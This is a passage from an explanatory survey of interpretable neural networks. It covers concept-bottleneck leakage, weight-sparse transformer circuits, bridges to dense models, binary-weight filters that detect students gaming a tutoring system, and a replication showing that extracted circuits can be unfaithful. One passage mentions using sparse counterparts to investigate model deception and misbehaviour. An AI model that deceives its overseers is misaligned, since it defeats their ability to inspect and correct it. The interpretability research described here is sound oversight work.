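In the first three rows, the limit works as intended, since random concepts fall well behind the best method. In the last row, random concepts beat LF-CBM and come within seven points of VLG-CBM. The fitting procedure could choose from 512 random sums, and evidently the best five for each bird still carried a lot of information. A limit of five reduces leakage but doesn't reliably stop it.

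The limit on the number of weights has to apply during fitting. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in trained bird classifiers, 49% of LF-CBM's decisions changed, as did 81% and 98% for two other methods. Listing only such a model's top five concepts therefore leaves out much of what determined its answer.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) points out that with three classes, a limit of five concepts per class allows at most 15 in the whole model. It instead counts how many concepts make up most of the total contribution to each decision, so the vocabulary can be large while each explanation stays short. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) argues that a sparse linear layer can itself encourage leakage, because if the true relation between concepts and classes isn't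 linear, the layer compensates by combining correlated concepts, some of them irrelevant. The paper recommends a nonlinear output layer.

Another option is to split the decision into steps, each with its own concepts. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that a tree with m decision points needs on the order of m times as many random concepts as a single layer to keep the classes separable, which makes leakage harder.

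One direct test for leakage is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain. The labels then carry no information about the images, so a model that depends on their meaning should do no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that LF-CBM leaks strongly, because its output layer uses the exact strengths of the concept neurons. *Clarity* (2026) finds that modern concept models can reach high accuracy by departing from the named meanings. The test is worth running on any concept model, including sparse ones, because using fewer concepts doesn't make their names accurate.

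### Training a whole transformer with sparse weights

Gao and colleagues made every layer of a transformer sparse, not just the output layer, along with the biases and the tables that connect words to the network. After each step of AdamW, a standard form of gradient descent, they applied the gradually tightening top-k limit described earlier. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

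Most of their models have a residual stream of 2,048 channels. A neuron in an ordinary transformer takes input from all of them. A neuron that keeps 1 weight in 100 takes input from about 20, which a person can go through one by one. At 1 in 1,000, the average would be two, so the rule that every neuron keeps at least four connections would take effect.

The constraint also gives single channels a meaning that they lack in an ordinary transformer. As explained at the start, an ordinary network can store a + b and a − b in place of a and b and behave identically. With sparse weights, a neuron that needs only a reads one channel if a is stored separately, but two if the values are mixed, because a is half the sum of a + b and a − b. Limiting the number of connections therefore favors keeping a in its own channel.

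Gao and colleagues also limit activations mildly, keeping only the largest quarter by absolute value at each point where the network reads, writes or computes something. Keeping fewer worsened the trade-off between prediction and circuit size. Both weights and activations can be negative, so contributions can still cancel, but a reader has few of them to add up.

One part of the network, a table with a number for every pair of tokens, is kept dense on purpose. Each number affects how likely the second token is to follow the first. The table's meaning is obvious, and with it the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs. The training text was 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple Python code and 25 billion tokens of more varied Python code, all written by language models.

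For a network of fixed size, reducing the number of non-zero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the *number* of non-zero weights the same made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. The wider network has more possible positions for the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them. More training text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. The learned gates of Louizos and colleagues, described earlier, gave a slightly higher loss than top-k at every level of sparsity tested.

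### How the circuits are found

In each of the 20 tasks, the network must choose between two possible continuations of a piece of code. For example, it chooses between `.add` and `+=`, depending on whether a variable holds a set or a string, or between `in` and a colon, depending on whether a loop began with `for` or `while`. The search for a circuit follows the same steps for every task and network.

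1. Give every node an on-off mask. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. The mask is the same for every token and every example.
2. Fix the activation of each switched-off node at its average over the training text.
3. Train the masks to minimise the loss on the task plus a charge for every node that stays on. The weights of the network don't change.
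4. Adjust the number of nodes until the loss is exactly 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% for the right continuation.
5. Count the non-zero weights between the remaining nodes. These are the circuit's edges.

The search's results depend heavily on its settings, so Gao and colleagues ran it 256 times for each network and task with automatically chosen settings. Selecting nodes by a quick estimate of their importance instead gave much larger circuits.

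At equal pretraining loss, the sparse network's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense network's. Some of this difference comes from how edges are counted, as noted earlier. But the counting method alone can't explain why a few nodes can perform the task while everything else is fixed at its average. The sparse network's circuits were also necessary for the tasks, since switching off only their nodes severely damaged performance.

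### Closing a string

A Python string that opens with a single or double quotation mark must close with the same kind. The circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two stages. Gao and colleagues drew all of it in one diagram, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives a version for general readers.

In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects the mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later, an attention head uses the detector to find the mark and copies the other neuron's value to the end of the string, where a positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value favours a single one.

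Suppose, for illustration, that the detector gives the opening mark an attention score of 5 and three other tokens a score of 0. Softmax then gives the mark a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 3) ≈ 0.98. If the type neuron outputs 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head passes on 0.98 or −0.98, with almost no interference from the text in between.

The two neurons and two attention channels in this account have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 presumably matter for other code. When Gao and colleagues looked at the nodes across all the training text, only some still had a single clear meaning. "It detects quotation marks" is a good description of a node in this task but may be incomplete elsewhere.

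### A bracket counter that fails on long lists

In another task, the network has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. To do this it has to count, and its counting method has a flaw.

The opening bracket first activates three residual channels. An attention head then combines them into a detector. The head's attention scores are almost the same for every token, so it averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far. If the average is above a threshold, a head in a later layer makes the model output two brackets.

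An average depends on length as well as the number of brackets. Suppose the detector outputs 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.07.

| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 80 | 0.025 | One, wrong |
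| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | Two, wrong |

Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and then produced them in the full network, without switching off any part of it. This is better evidence than a plausible description, because the predictions were about inputs they had not yet tried. Long lists also caused errors in dense networks of similar ability. Those networks may average in the same way, but the errors alone don't prove it.

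To reach this simple account, Gao and colleagues manually removed 59 more attention channels and neurons that seemed redundant, and rescaled two activations to compensate. They warn that this kind of rescaling can hide superposition. They could only partly explain the circuit for a third task, which was to track whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type, and a later head uses that name to look up the type.

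They picked all three tasks because the circuits looked simple, so these are probably among the most readable of the 20. When Gao and colleagues announced the work on the Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it would extend to things such as a model's high-level goals, which must involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues concede in the paper that circuits for complex behaviour in capable models would be extremely large even if everything went well, and that people might need automated tools to understand them.

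### What it costs

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is mostly because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying whole blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered irregularly through a block save no time. On an H100, a common chip for AI, the units that multiply blocks do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the slower units that handle everything else do about 60 trillion. According to Gao and colleagues, the slower units become the better choice only when fewer than 1% of the weights are non-zero.

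Training is also inefficient, because finding which weights are among the largest after a step requires the gradient for all of them, including those now at zero. Gao and colleagues think that better software and fewer dead neurons would help, but that sparse networks of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones. They therefore consider it unlikely that anyone will train a leading model this way.

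Size is a separate problem, because the researchers could not get beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing readability. In the more complex circuits, a concept is often still spread over several nodes that also do other things, though much less than in dense networks. Even a node with a single meaning may need more than a yes-or-no description. For example, one node in the bracket circuit has three levels, for code outside a list, inside one list, and inside two nested lists.

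### Bridges to an existing network

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse network to explain a dense one that already exists. They train the sparse network alongside it, with a translator, called a bridge, before every attention step and every layer of neurons. If d and s are the dense and sparse activations at point i, the bridge consists of two functions with

$$f_i(d_i) \approx s_i, \qquad g_i(s_i) \approx d_i$$

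The first is a linear map followed by top-k, and the second is a linear map. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose entries are the channels of another working network.

Even if its activations match the dense network's, the sparse network might use the information in them differently, so the training loss also includes mixed runs. In a mixed run, one network processes the text up to some point, a bridge translates its activations, and the other network does the rest. The final prediction should match the dense network's, whichever network goes first. With eight points there would be 256 ways to mix the two, so training covers only runs that switch once.

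Gao and colleagues ran two demonstrations on a four-layer dense network. In the first, they took code with a double quotation mark and found the sparse channel that represents the type of mark. They calculated how that channel would differ for a single mark, translated the difference through the bridge, and added it to the dense network's activations. This steeply raised the dense network's probability of closing with a single mark.

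The other task depends on how a line begins. `while True` needs a colon after it, and `return True` needs a new line. A channel marks lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`. Shifting it so that a `return` line looked like a `while` line made the colon more likely in the dense network, but the effect was weaker.

Both experiments show that the translated directions influence the dense network in the expected way, but not that the dense network uses the same circuit, since each experiment changes one channel and measures only the output. With bridges, people are also again reading one model to learn about another, which is the main weakness of sparse autoencoders.

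### Attempts to cut the cost

OpenAI's article suggests two ways to reduce the compute needed: extracting sparse circuits from dense networks, and finding more efficient ways to train readable networks. Work in 2026 has made more progress on extraction.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, take a finished weight matrix W and approximate it by the product of two sparse matrices. They choose A and B to minimise

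$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2$$

with at most K non-zero entries in A and B together, where h stands for activations that occur on real text. The product creates a set of units between the two matrices, each of which reads a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. For example, if ten inputs all affect ten outputs in the same proportions, W needs 100 weights for this. One unit in the middle does it with ten connections in and ten out.

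They applied this to all 48 attention and neuron matrices of GPT-2 small and compared the result with a sparse model of the same kind trained from scratch using Gao and colleagues' method.

| | Text used | Non-zero weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorized | 4.2 million tokens | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
| Factorized, then fine-tuned | 20.6 million tokens | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse from the start | 2,884 million tokens | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

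Fine-tuning adjusts only the non-zero entries. The factorized model thus matches the model trained from scratch with less than 1% of the text, although it also benefits from all the text used to train the original GPT-2. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were about equally small. On the other two, switching off the circuit in the model trained from scratch did not hurt its performance, so the search had failed to find what that model relied on. The factorized model's circuits passed this test.

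This is a large saving, but the factorized model is much less sparse than the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. It keeps about a third as many non-zero weights as the original matrices had, compared with 1 in 1,000 in theirs. Yan and colleagues also tried larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one matrix in each comparison. They offer little evidence about what the units mean. In a circuit for comparing numbers, four of the six units they examined related to numbers or quantities, and they caution against assuming that every unit has a single meaning.

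Draye and colleagues also adapt a finished model, by making its attention sparse, and suggest combining this with sparse weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, which tries to explain weights one at a time, describes a model that Drori (2026) trained with a sparse core and a dense output layer. This model lost less predictive ability than one that was sparse throughout. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) applies Gao and colleagues' method to small models and takes its example circuits from networks in which 75% of the weights are zero, a compromise between size and readability.

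None of this work has produced a large network that is sparse throughout. Barez and colleagues still say in their November 2026 survey that it is hard to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and that training them is much more expensive than usual. Gao and colleagues' long-term aim is a fully readable model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which is still far off.

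Two prominent teams have moved away from trying to explain a whole model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of a model's mechanisms and now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that companies need to investigate misbehaviour in models they already use, and a method that requires a new and far more expensive model is poorly suited to that. Bridges might suit it better, since Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse counterpart only for a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception.

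Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the need for any of this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that early image networks had unreadable neurons mainly because of fixable design problems. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata extends the claim to most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters, and presents it as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, neurons would be readable without sparse weights. Sparse weights would still reduce the number of connections, because each neuron in an ordinary network has thousands of them, even when its meaning is clear.

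## A worked case: binary weights that spell out patterns of student behaviour

With sparse weights, a reader can see which connections exist, but each connection still has its own strength, which affects how the evidence adds up. With binary weights, every connection is either present or absent, so a neuron's weights are a list of conditions.

The idea dates from 1997, when Duch, Adamczak and Grabczewski, in *Extraction of crisp logical rules using constrained backpropagation networks*, trained small classifiers with two extra terms in the loss. One was weight decay, which shrank weights towards 0, and the other pushed the remaining weights to 1 or −1. Suppose a neuron ends up with weights of 1, −1 and 0 on three yes-or-no inputs, and its sigmoid is so steep that it acts as a switch at 0.5. The neuron is on only if the first input is present and the second is absent, whatever the third is,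 and a person can write that down as a logical rule.

On Iris, a standard set of flower measurements, two such rules were right 98.7% of the time. On a mushroom dataset, one rule was 98.52% accurate, and adding three more made the classification perfect. These datasets are easy, but the results show that a trained network can sometimes be reduced to a few logical rules.

The order of the steps matters, since the procedure selects the connections the network needs before making their weights binary. Duch's *C-MLP2LN, Constructive MLP converted to Logical Network* describes training one hidden neuron at a time, starting with very weak weight decay. The procedure makes the decay ten times stronger whenever the error stops falling, until a further increase makes the error jump. It then goes back one step, deletes all weights smaller than 0.1, and replaces the decay with the second term. Training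 continues with steeper and steeper sigmoids until every weight is within 0.05 of 0, 1 or −1. The procedure then rounds the weights and trains the next neuron on the remaining examples.

### Students who game the system

Pinto and Paquette applied the same idea to records of students using Cognitive Tutor Algebra, a program that sets mathematical problems and gives hints on request. Some students "game the system", exploiting the software to get answers without learning the material. For example, they may guess repeatedly or click through the hints to the last one, the bottom-out hint, which gives the answer.

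The data come from 59 students over a school year. An expert labelled 10,397 short clips of their actions, 708 of them (6.8%) as gaming. Pinto and Paquette kept the 85% of clips with exactly five actions. They used 5,249 for training, 1,313 for validation and 2,170 for the final test.

Each action has a set of yes-or-no features, such as whether the answer was incorrect or similar to the one before. Paquette, de Carvalho and Baker developed these features in 2014 by asking an expert to think aloud while judging clips. They also wrote down 13 patterns that indicate gaming. In one, the student asks for help while looking for the bottom-out hint, gives an incorrect answer, and then gives a similar one that is also incorrect. Pinto and Paquette wanted a network to learn patterns of this form from the labels alone.

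### Four penalties on the filters

Their network has a single convolutional layer with 2,048 filters. Each filter is a table of weights with one row per feature and one column for each of three consecutive actions, and the network slides it along the clip. The weights in an ordinary filter can be any numbers, so Pinto and Paquette added four penalties to the loss.

| Aim | Penalty | What a reader gains |
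|---|---|---|
| Binary weights | $\lvert w^2 - w \rvert$ for each weight w | Each entry is either required or ignored |
| Few features | $\mathrm{ReLU}(r^{\,a-n} - b)$ for an action with n positive weights | A shorter list of conditions |
| One submission type | $\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 1)$ for an action with s submission types | Each action is at most one of a help request, a correct answer and an incorrect answer |
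| Possible combinations | $\min(h^2, t^2)$ for each action | No pattern describes an action that cannot occur |

The first penalty is zero when a weight is 0 or 1. It is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 and 0.24 for a weight of −0.2, so it discourages negative weights as well as those between 0 and 1.

The researcher chooses r, a and b in the second penalty. With r = 0.5, a = 3 and b = 1, the penalty is 0 for an action with three positive weights, 1 for an action with four, and 3 for an action with five.

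In the fourth, h is the average weight of the features that only a help request can have, and t is the average weight of the features that only an attempt at an answer can have. Suppose a filter requires two of five help features and two of ten attempt features in the same action. Then h is 0.4 and t is 0.2, so the penalty is 0.04. The penalty is zero if the filter requires no features from one of the groups. Without this penalty, a filter could be readable but useless because it requires a combination of features that never occurs.

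The first penalty comes from Jiang and Bosch (2021), in *Predictive Sequential Pattern Mining via Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained filters to predict students' next actions, then used the filters' activations to predict grades. Across seven online courses, the correlation between predicted and actual grades averaged 0.47 for both constrained and ordinary filters. The constraint therefore did not weaken grade prediction overall, although the correlation was slightly higher in some courses and slightly lower in others.

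### A matching layer with nothing to learn

Readable filters would not be enough if a conventional output layer then combined them with learned weights. A reader would have to study those weights too, and a filter that matched a clip might still have little effect on the prediction. Pinto and Paquette replaced this layer with one that has no learned weights of its own. It takes each filter at the position in the clip where it fits best, and calculates

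$$z = \frac{\text{sum of the filter's weights on features present in the clip}}{\text{sum of all the filter's weights}}, \qquad a = \sigma\big(t\,(z - 0.99)\big)$$

where σ is the sigmoid and t now stands for its steepness. Take a filter with three positive entries: a help request, then an incorrect answer, then a similar answer. With an illustrative steepness of 100, the results are as follows.

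| Entries present in the clip | z | t(z − 0.99) | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Two of three | 0.667 | −32.3 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |

The layer then takes a weighted average of the values of a for all filters. The largest value gets so much of the weight that the average is close to the maximum. If the result is at least 0.5, the network labels the clip as gaming. In effect, it does so if at least one filter matches completely, and partial matches do not count. The finished network is therefore a list of patterns joined by "or", each made of conditions joined by "and".

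A zero in a filter means that the feature doesn't matter, so a pattern cannot require a feature to be absent. The data partly make up for this by pairing some features with their opposites, such as "repeated step" and "not repeated step". The same trick lets a network with non-negative weights solve XOR.

The matching layer also needs the weights to be very close to binary. If the three-entry filter has small leftover weights on other features, they increase the denominator of z. Once they add up to more than about 0.03, z falls below 0.99 even when all three required features are present, and a falls below 0.5. A penalty permits these leftover weights, so a reader who rounds a half-trained filter to zeros and ones may see a match that the network does not detect.

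### Why binary weights had to come last

Pinto and Paquette introduced the constraints one at a time and strengthened each gradually. To give the filters time to learn, they trained a conventional output layer alongside the matching layer and slowly shifted the prediction from the conventional layer to the matching layer. The finished model uses only the matching layer.

They searched over different starting times, growth rates and orders, and got the best results with this order:

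1. the matching layer
2. possible combinations
3. one submission type
4. few features
5. binary weights

Learning patterns that matched any clip exactly was often difficult when the matching layer came too late. If the binary penalty came too early, the weights were hard to change, even when the other penalties were high.

The shape of the binary penalty explains this second problem. The penalty pushes weights between 0 and 0.5 down and weights between 0.5 and 1 up. The downward push is strongest near 0, so a weight that has settled there can become 1 only if the rest of the loss pushes it past 0.5 against this resistance. Applying the penalty early therefore locks in the random starting weights. Jiang and Bosch had the same problem when their networks satisfied the constraints immediately and then got stuck. They trained for five epochs (passes through the data) without the constraints and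 phased them in over the next ten, which raised the average correlation in the seven courses from 0.44 to 0.47.

Even with the best order, Pinto and Paquette found that the gradients eventually vanished. By switching off individual constraints, they traced the problem to the combination of binary weights and the matching layer. The three-entry filter shows how this can happen. When two of its three entries are present, the slope of the sigmoid is about 10⁻¹², so the filter gets almost no gradient even though it is one entry away from a match. With a steepness of 10, the slope would be about 0.4. Pinto and Paquette suspected that the sigmoid might become too steep too quickly, but had not confirmed it.

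Their workaround was to restart training repeatedly, in 50 "eras" of 200 epochs each. After each era they gave new random weights to every filter that was empty or had a precision below 0.3, meaning that fewer than 30% of the clips it matched were gaming. They also reset the four penalties to zero and phased them in again, which let the surviving filters change too. *Neural-based classification rule learning for sequential data* instead learns readable binary filters with a training strategy that enforces sparsity dynamically, and tests this approach on artificial data and peptides.

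### From 102,400 filters to 132 patterns

Because the filters hold everything the network learns, Pinto and Paquette could save them after each era and combine the best ones later. The 50 eras produced 102,400 filters, of which 25,981 had a precision above 0.3. Most of these were duplicates, partly because good filters carried over from one era to the next, and only 1,359 were distinct.

Many of the remaining filters were redundant. If one pattern requires a help request followed by an incorrect answer, and another requires the same two things plus a similar answer, every clip that matches the second also matches the first. The second can never change the prediction. Pinto and Paquette deleted such patterns, which left 210. They sorted these by precision on the training clips, added them one by one, and used the validation clips to decide where to stop. The final model has 132 patterns.

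Because of the restarting and filtering, the model is a less direct product of training than the phrase "a network trained under constraints" suggests. Gradient descent generated candidate patterns, and a separate procedure selected the ones that make up the model. This doesn't make the model less faithful, since the 132 patterns still determine every prediction.

### How well the patterns detect gaming

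Accuracy is a poor measure here because gaming is rare. A detector that never reported gaming would be right on about 94% of the test clips, more than the network's 90.9%. Pinto and Paquette therefore compare models by Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the expert's labels beyond chance, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Precision is the share of flagged clips that are gaming, and recall is the share of gaming clips that the model flags.

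| | Expert-written patterns | Learned patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patterns | 13 | 132 |
| Average positive features (three-action patterns) | 4.9 | 12.0 |
| Kappa on the test clips | 0.330 | 0.319 |
| Precision | 0.307 | 0.324 |
| Recall | 0.528 | 0.422 |

We can estimate from the network's rates that about 135 of the test clips are gaming and that the network flags about 176 clips, about 57 of them correctly. At the expert patterns' rates, a model would flag about 230 clips, about 71 of them correctly. With so few gaming clips, a difference of 0.011 in kappa is too small to matter. However, the learned patterns have more conditions than the expert patterns, so they cause fewer false alarms but miss more gaming.

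An earlier machine-learning model had a kappa of 0.218 on held-out clips. An ensemble of simple classifiers, using features engineered from the expert's analysis, reached 0.376 on the same test set, somewhat better than either list of patterns. Pinto and Paquette do not compare their model with an unconstrained version of the same network, so we cannot tell how much of the gap between their model and the ensemble comes from the constraints. They planned to test this by removing the constraints one at a time.

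They also take the test result, too generously, as a sign that the model did not overfit, or learn accidents of the training clips. Its kappa fell from 0.541 on the training clips to 0.319 on the test clips, while the expert-written patterns' kappa fell only from 0.430 to 0.330. Some drop is expected when a procedure keeps the patterns that were most precise on the training data, but this one is large.

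### Patterns that the expert did not write

The network did not rediscover any of the expert's patterns. To compare the two sets, Pinto and Paquette adjusted the expert's patterns to a length of three actions and counted how many entries they would have to change to turn one pattern into another. On average, a learned pattern differed from an expert pattern by 13.5 entries. Only three pairs differed by as few as three to five entries.

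The large average distance between the learned and expert patterns is hard to interpret. The learned patterns are almost as far from each other, at 12.9 on average, and a pattern with 12 entries must differ from one with five in at least seven places. A learned pattern that contains all five of an expert pattern's conditions and adds seven more is a narrower version of that pattern, yet the distance between them is seven. A more useful comparison would check how many learned patterns contain an expert pattern, or how often the two sets flag the same clips.

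The length of the learned patterns is a clearer problem, because one of the four penalties was supposed to keep them short. Pinto and Paquette think the constraints may have been so restrictive that training kept returning to the same poor solutions. Some conditions may also be nearly redundant. If students who repeat a wrong answer almost always stay in the same part of the problem, adding "did not switch context" to a pattern barely changes which clips it matches. One could remove each condition in turn and leave it out if the matches stay almost the same. That would shorten the patterns with little loss of accuracy.

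### Are 132 patterns intelligible?

The model is faithful in an unusually strong sense, because the patterns contain everything it has learned and the rule for using them is fixed. Whether the model is intelligible depends on what a reader wants to know.

If the network flags a clip, a single matching pattern explains why. An average pattern has 12 conditions spread over three actions, which is long but manageable. Pinto and Paquette show how to turn one into a short account, in which the student looked for the bottom-out hint, guessed wrong, and then tried again without reading the error message. They suggest that a language model could write such accounts. But a language model might drop or add a condition, and the account would then lose some of the faithfulness that the constraints were meant to secure. Using a fixed phrase for each feature would be safer but less fluent.

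Explaining why the network did not flag a clip is harder, because the reader has to check that none of the 132 patterns match. Understanding the whole model is harder still, because the learned patterns contain about 1,600 conditions in total, compared with fewer than 70 in the expert's 13 patterns. Jiang and Bosch describe 25 patterns as few enough to review by hand, and found patterns with several features per action harder to interpret than patterns with one. By both standards, 132 patterns with about four features per action are a lot to read.

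Much of the model's readability also comes from its inputs. An entry such as "similar answer" makes sense because experts designed and named that feature. If the inputs were pixels, the same penalties would produce a table of zeros and ones that might mean nothing. Pinto and Paquette acknowledge that many real problems have no expert-designed features.

### Tests with people

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (Pinto and Paquette, 2024) describes a questionnaire that tests whether people can use the patterns. Participants see a clip as a grid with 24 features and five actions, next to several of the network's filters. In the forward simulation, they decide whether the network would classify the clip as gaming and, if so, which filter matches. In the counterfactual simulation, they see the network's classification and choose the one change that would reverse it, such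 as adding feature v07 to the second action.

The features have only code numbers, so participants can succeed by comparing grids without knowing what gaming is. Pinto and Paquette acknowledge that this weakens any claim to test more than surface-level understanding. The test still measures whether people can carry out the network's procedure correctly. With labelled features, it could also measure whether the patterns make sense to them.

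In *Intrinsically Interpretable Artificial Neural Networks For Learner Modeling*, Pinto, Paquette and Bosch aimed for 100 participants in their study, with five tasks of each kind. They also planned to vary the number of filters on the screen, because more errors with more filters would indicate that complexity makes the model harder to understand.

Pinto's (2025) dissertation, *Designing and evaluating a fully interpretable neural network for learner behavior detection*, reports that education researchers could accurately predict the model's outputs and identify how to change them, whether or not they knew machine learning. This is better evidence of readability than the pictures and word lists that support many other constrained networks. However, it only covers education researchers, and teachers with a class to run may find the patterns harder to use.

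In the last part of the project, Pinto interviewed an expert on gaming, who judged most of the learned patterns to be valid signs of it. This makes the failure to rediscover the expert-written patterns seem less worrying, because the network may have found signs that the earlier list left out. The interview plan mentions only patterns from the model. Mixing in invented patterns would have made the evidence stronger, because an expert who sees a plausible sequence of wrong answers and hints can probably find a reason to call it gaming.

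A valid sign of gaming can still be unreliable. On the test clips, about two-thirds of the model's alarms were false according to the expert's labels. A teacher given a clear and faithful explanation of each alarm would know exactly which actions had triggered it, but in most cases the student would not have been gaming.

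## Checking that what you read is what the network does

The 132 patterns in the student model are the whole model, so there is no need to check that they match it. A circuit does need this check, because it contains only the parts of a larger network that a search kept, and the intact network may use those parts differently.

### How a search can find the wrong circuit

Suppose a network has to choose between "she" and "he" after a name. Three neurons contribute to a score, and the network chooses "she" if the score is positive. After a female name the neurons contribute 4, −5 and 3, and after a male name they contribute the same numbers with opposite signs.

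| Neurons left on | Score after a female name | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (the full network) | 4 − 5 + 3 = 2 | she |
| A | 4 | she |
| C | 3 | she |
| A and B | −1 | he |
| B and C | −2 | he |

Neuron A alone gives the right answer with more confidence than the full network, so a search for the smallest circuit with the lowest loss will choose it. The explanation "A detects the gender of the name and decides the pronoun" is easy to understand but wrong. In the full network, B more than cancels A, and the answer is right only because C contributes too. Switching off A to check whether it is necessary would not expose the mistake, because B and C together give the wrong answer without it.

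A real network has thousands of neurons, and therefore many more combinations that happen to work.

### Drori's replication

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, looked for such errors in weight-sparse transformers. Drori trained two-layer models on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense, and the others kept 1/64, 1/200 or 1/500 of their weights. Drori then extracted circuits for three tasks, using nearly the same search as Gao and colleagues:

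- choosing "he" or "she" after a sentence opening with one name, such as "when mia was at the park"
- choosing "him" or "her" when there are two names and the pronoun refers to the first, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged"
- ending a sentence with a question mark or a full stop

The main difference was that Drori set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average, because this usually gave much smaller circuits.

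The original result mostly held up. On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. Drori also found four signs that the circuits, though they looked readable, did not describe the full models.

Drori tested the search on a nonsense task, where the correct answer was "when" after a sentence opening with a female name and "is" after one opening with a male name. No story would teach a model this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with a loss below 0.05. The real pronoun task took only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring, but the search could evidently build behaviour that the model had never learned.

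Second, the circuit lost an important attention pattern. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. The circuit left out every node that calculates this head's attention scores, so the head averaged over all the tokens. The circuit still worked because it kept only value nodes that are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. Someone reading the circuit would not learn that the head attends to the name in the full model.

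Some nodes also had different roles in the circuit and the full model. One was negative on female names in the circuit but positive on male names in the full model. Another separated questions from statements in the circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict the sentence type.

The last problem appeared on new inputs. For the second task, Drori ran the search only on sentences with one male and one female name. Two rules work equally well on these sentences: match the gender of the first name, or choose the opposite of the second name's gender. They give different pronouns when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on the mixed-gender sentences and 81% on the same-gender ones, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starts, and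 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, so they had used the second rule.

Both rules fit the search data equally well, so adding same-gender sentences might prevent this particular error. But this fix only helps when someone has already thought of the rival rule.

### The normalization loophole

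Drori also found one way a circuit can perform well with too few nodes. Before a transformer calculates its prediction, a normalization step divides the activations by their overall size. Suppose that size is 20 in the full network, and ten nodes each add 1 in the direction of the right answer. After normalization, the signal is 10/20 = 0.5. A circuit that keeps only one of these nodes, and little else, might have activations of size 2. Its signal would also be 1/2 = 0.5, even though nine of the ten nodes are missing.

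One fix is to save the divisor from the full network and use it in the circuit. The lone node then contributes only 1/20 = 0.05, so the search has to keep more nodes. Drori tried this, and the circuits became much larger. On the same-gender sentences, they behaved more like the full model than the earlier circuits did in the 3,072-channel network, but less like it in the 1,024-channel one. Drori tuned the search settings once per model and used them for all 100 runs, so luck in the tuning may explain part of this difference. Using the saved divisor still seems right in principle, but it doesn't make a circuit faithful.

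### What the replication leaves open

Drori blames the search and draws no conclusion about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. The experiments also differ from the original ones in important ways, since the models had only two layers, the tasks involved English instead of code, and the switched-off nodes were set to zero. Drori suspects that setting them to their average values would have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits would have needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name.

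At least one of the original circuits also has better support. Gao and colleagues used their bracket counter to predict errors that the full network then made, and Drori's failed circuits could not have made such predictions for same-gender sentences. But the claim that circuits in sparse networks are one-sixteenth the size of those in dense networks depends on the method used to search for them. Drori suggests choosing a measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, and repeating the comparison. The claim might or might not hold, since a better search would probably enlarge the circuits of both kinds of network.

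### Random and adversarial ablation

A commenter on Drori's post who had seen similar failures proposed switching off varying subsets of the nodes outside the circuit instead of always switching off all of them. The subsets can be random, or an optimizer can search for the one that hurts the circuit's performance most, which is called adversarial ablation. In the three-neuron example, the circuit consisting of A alone fails when B is left on, while the circuit consisting of A and C outputs "she" whether B is on or off.

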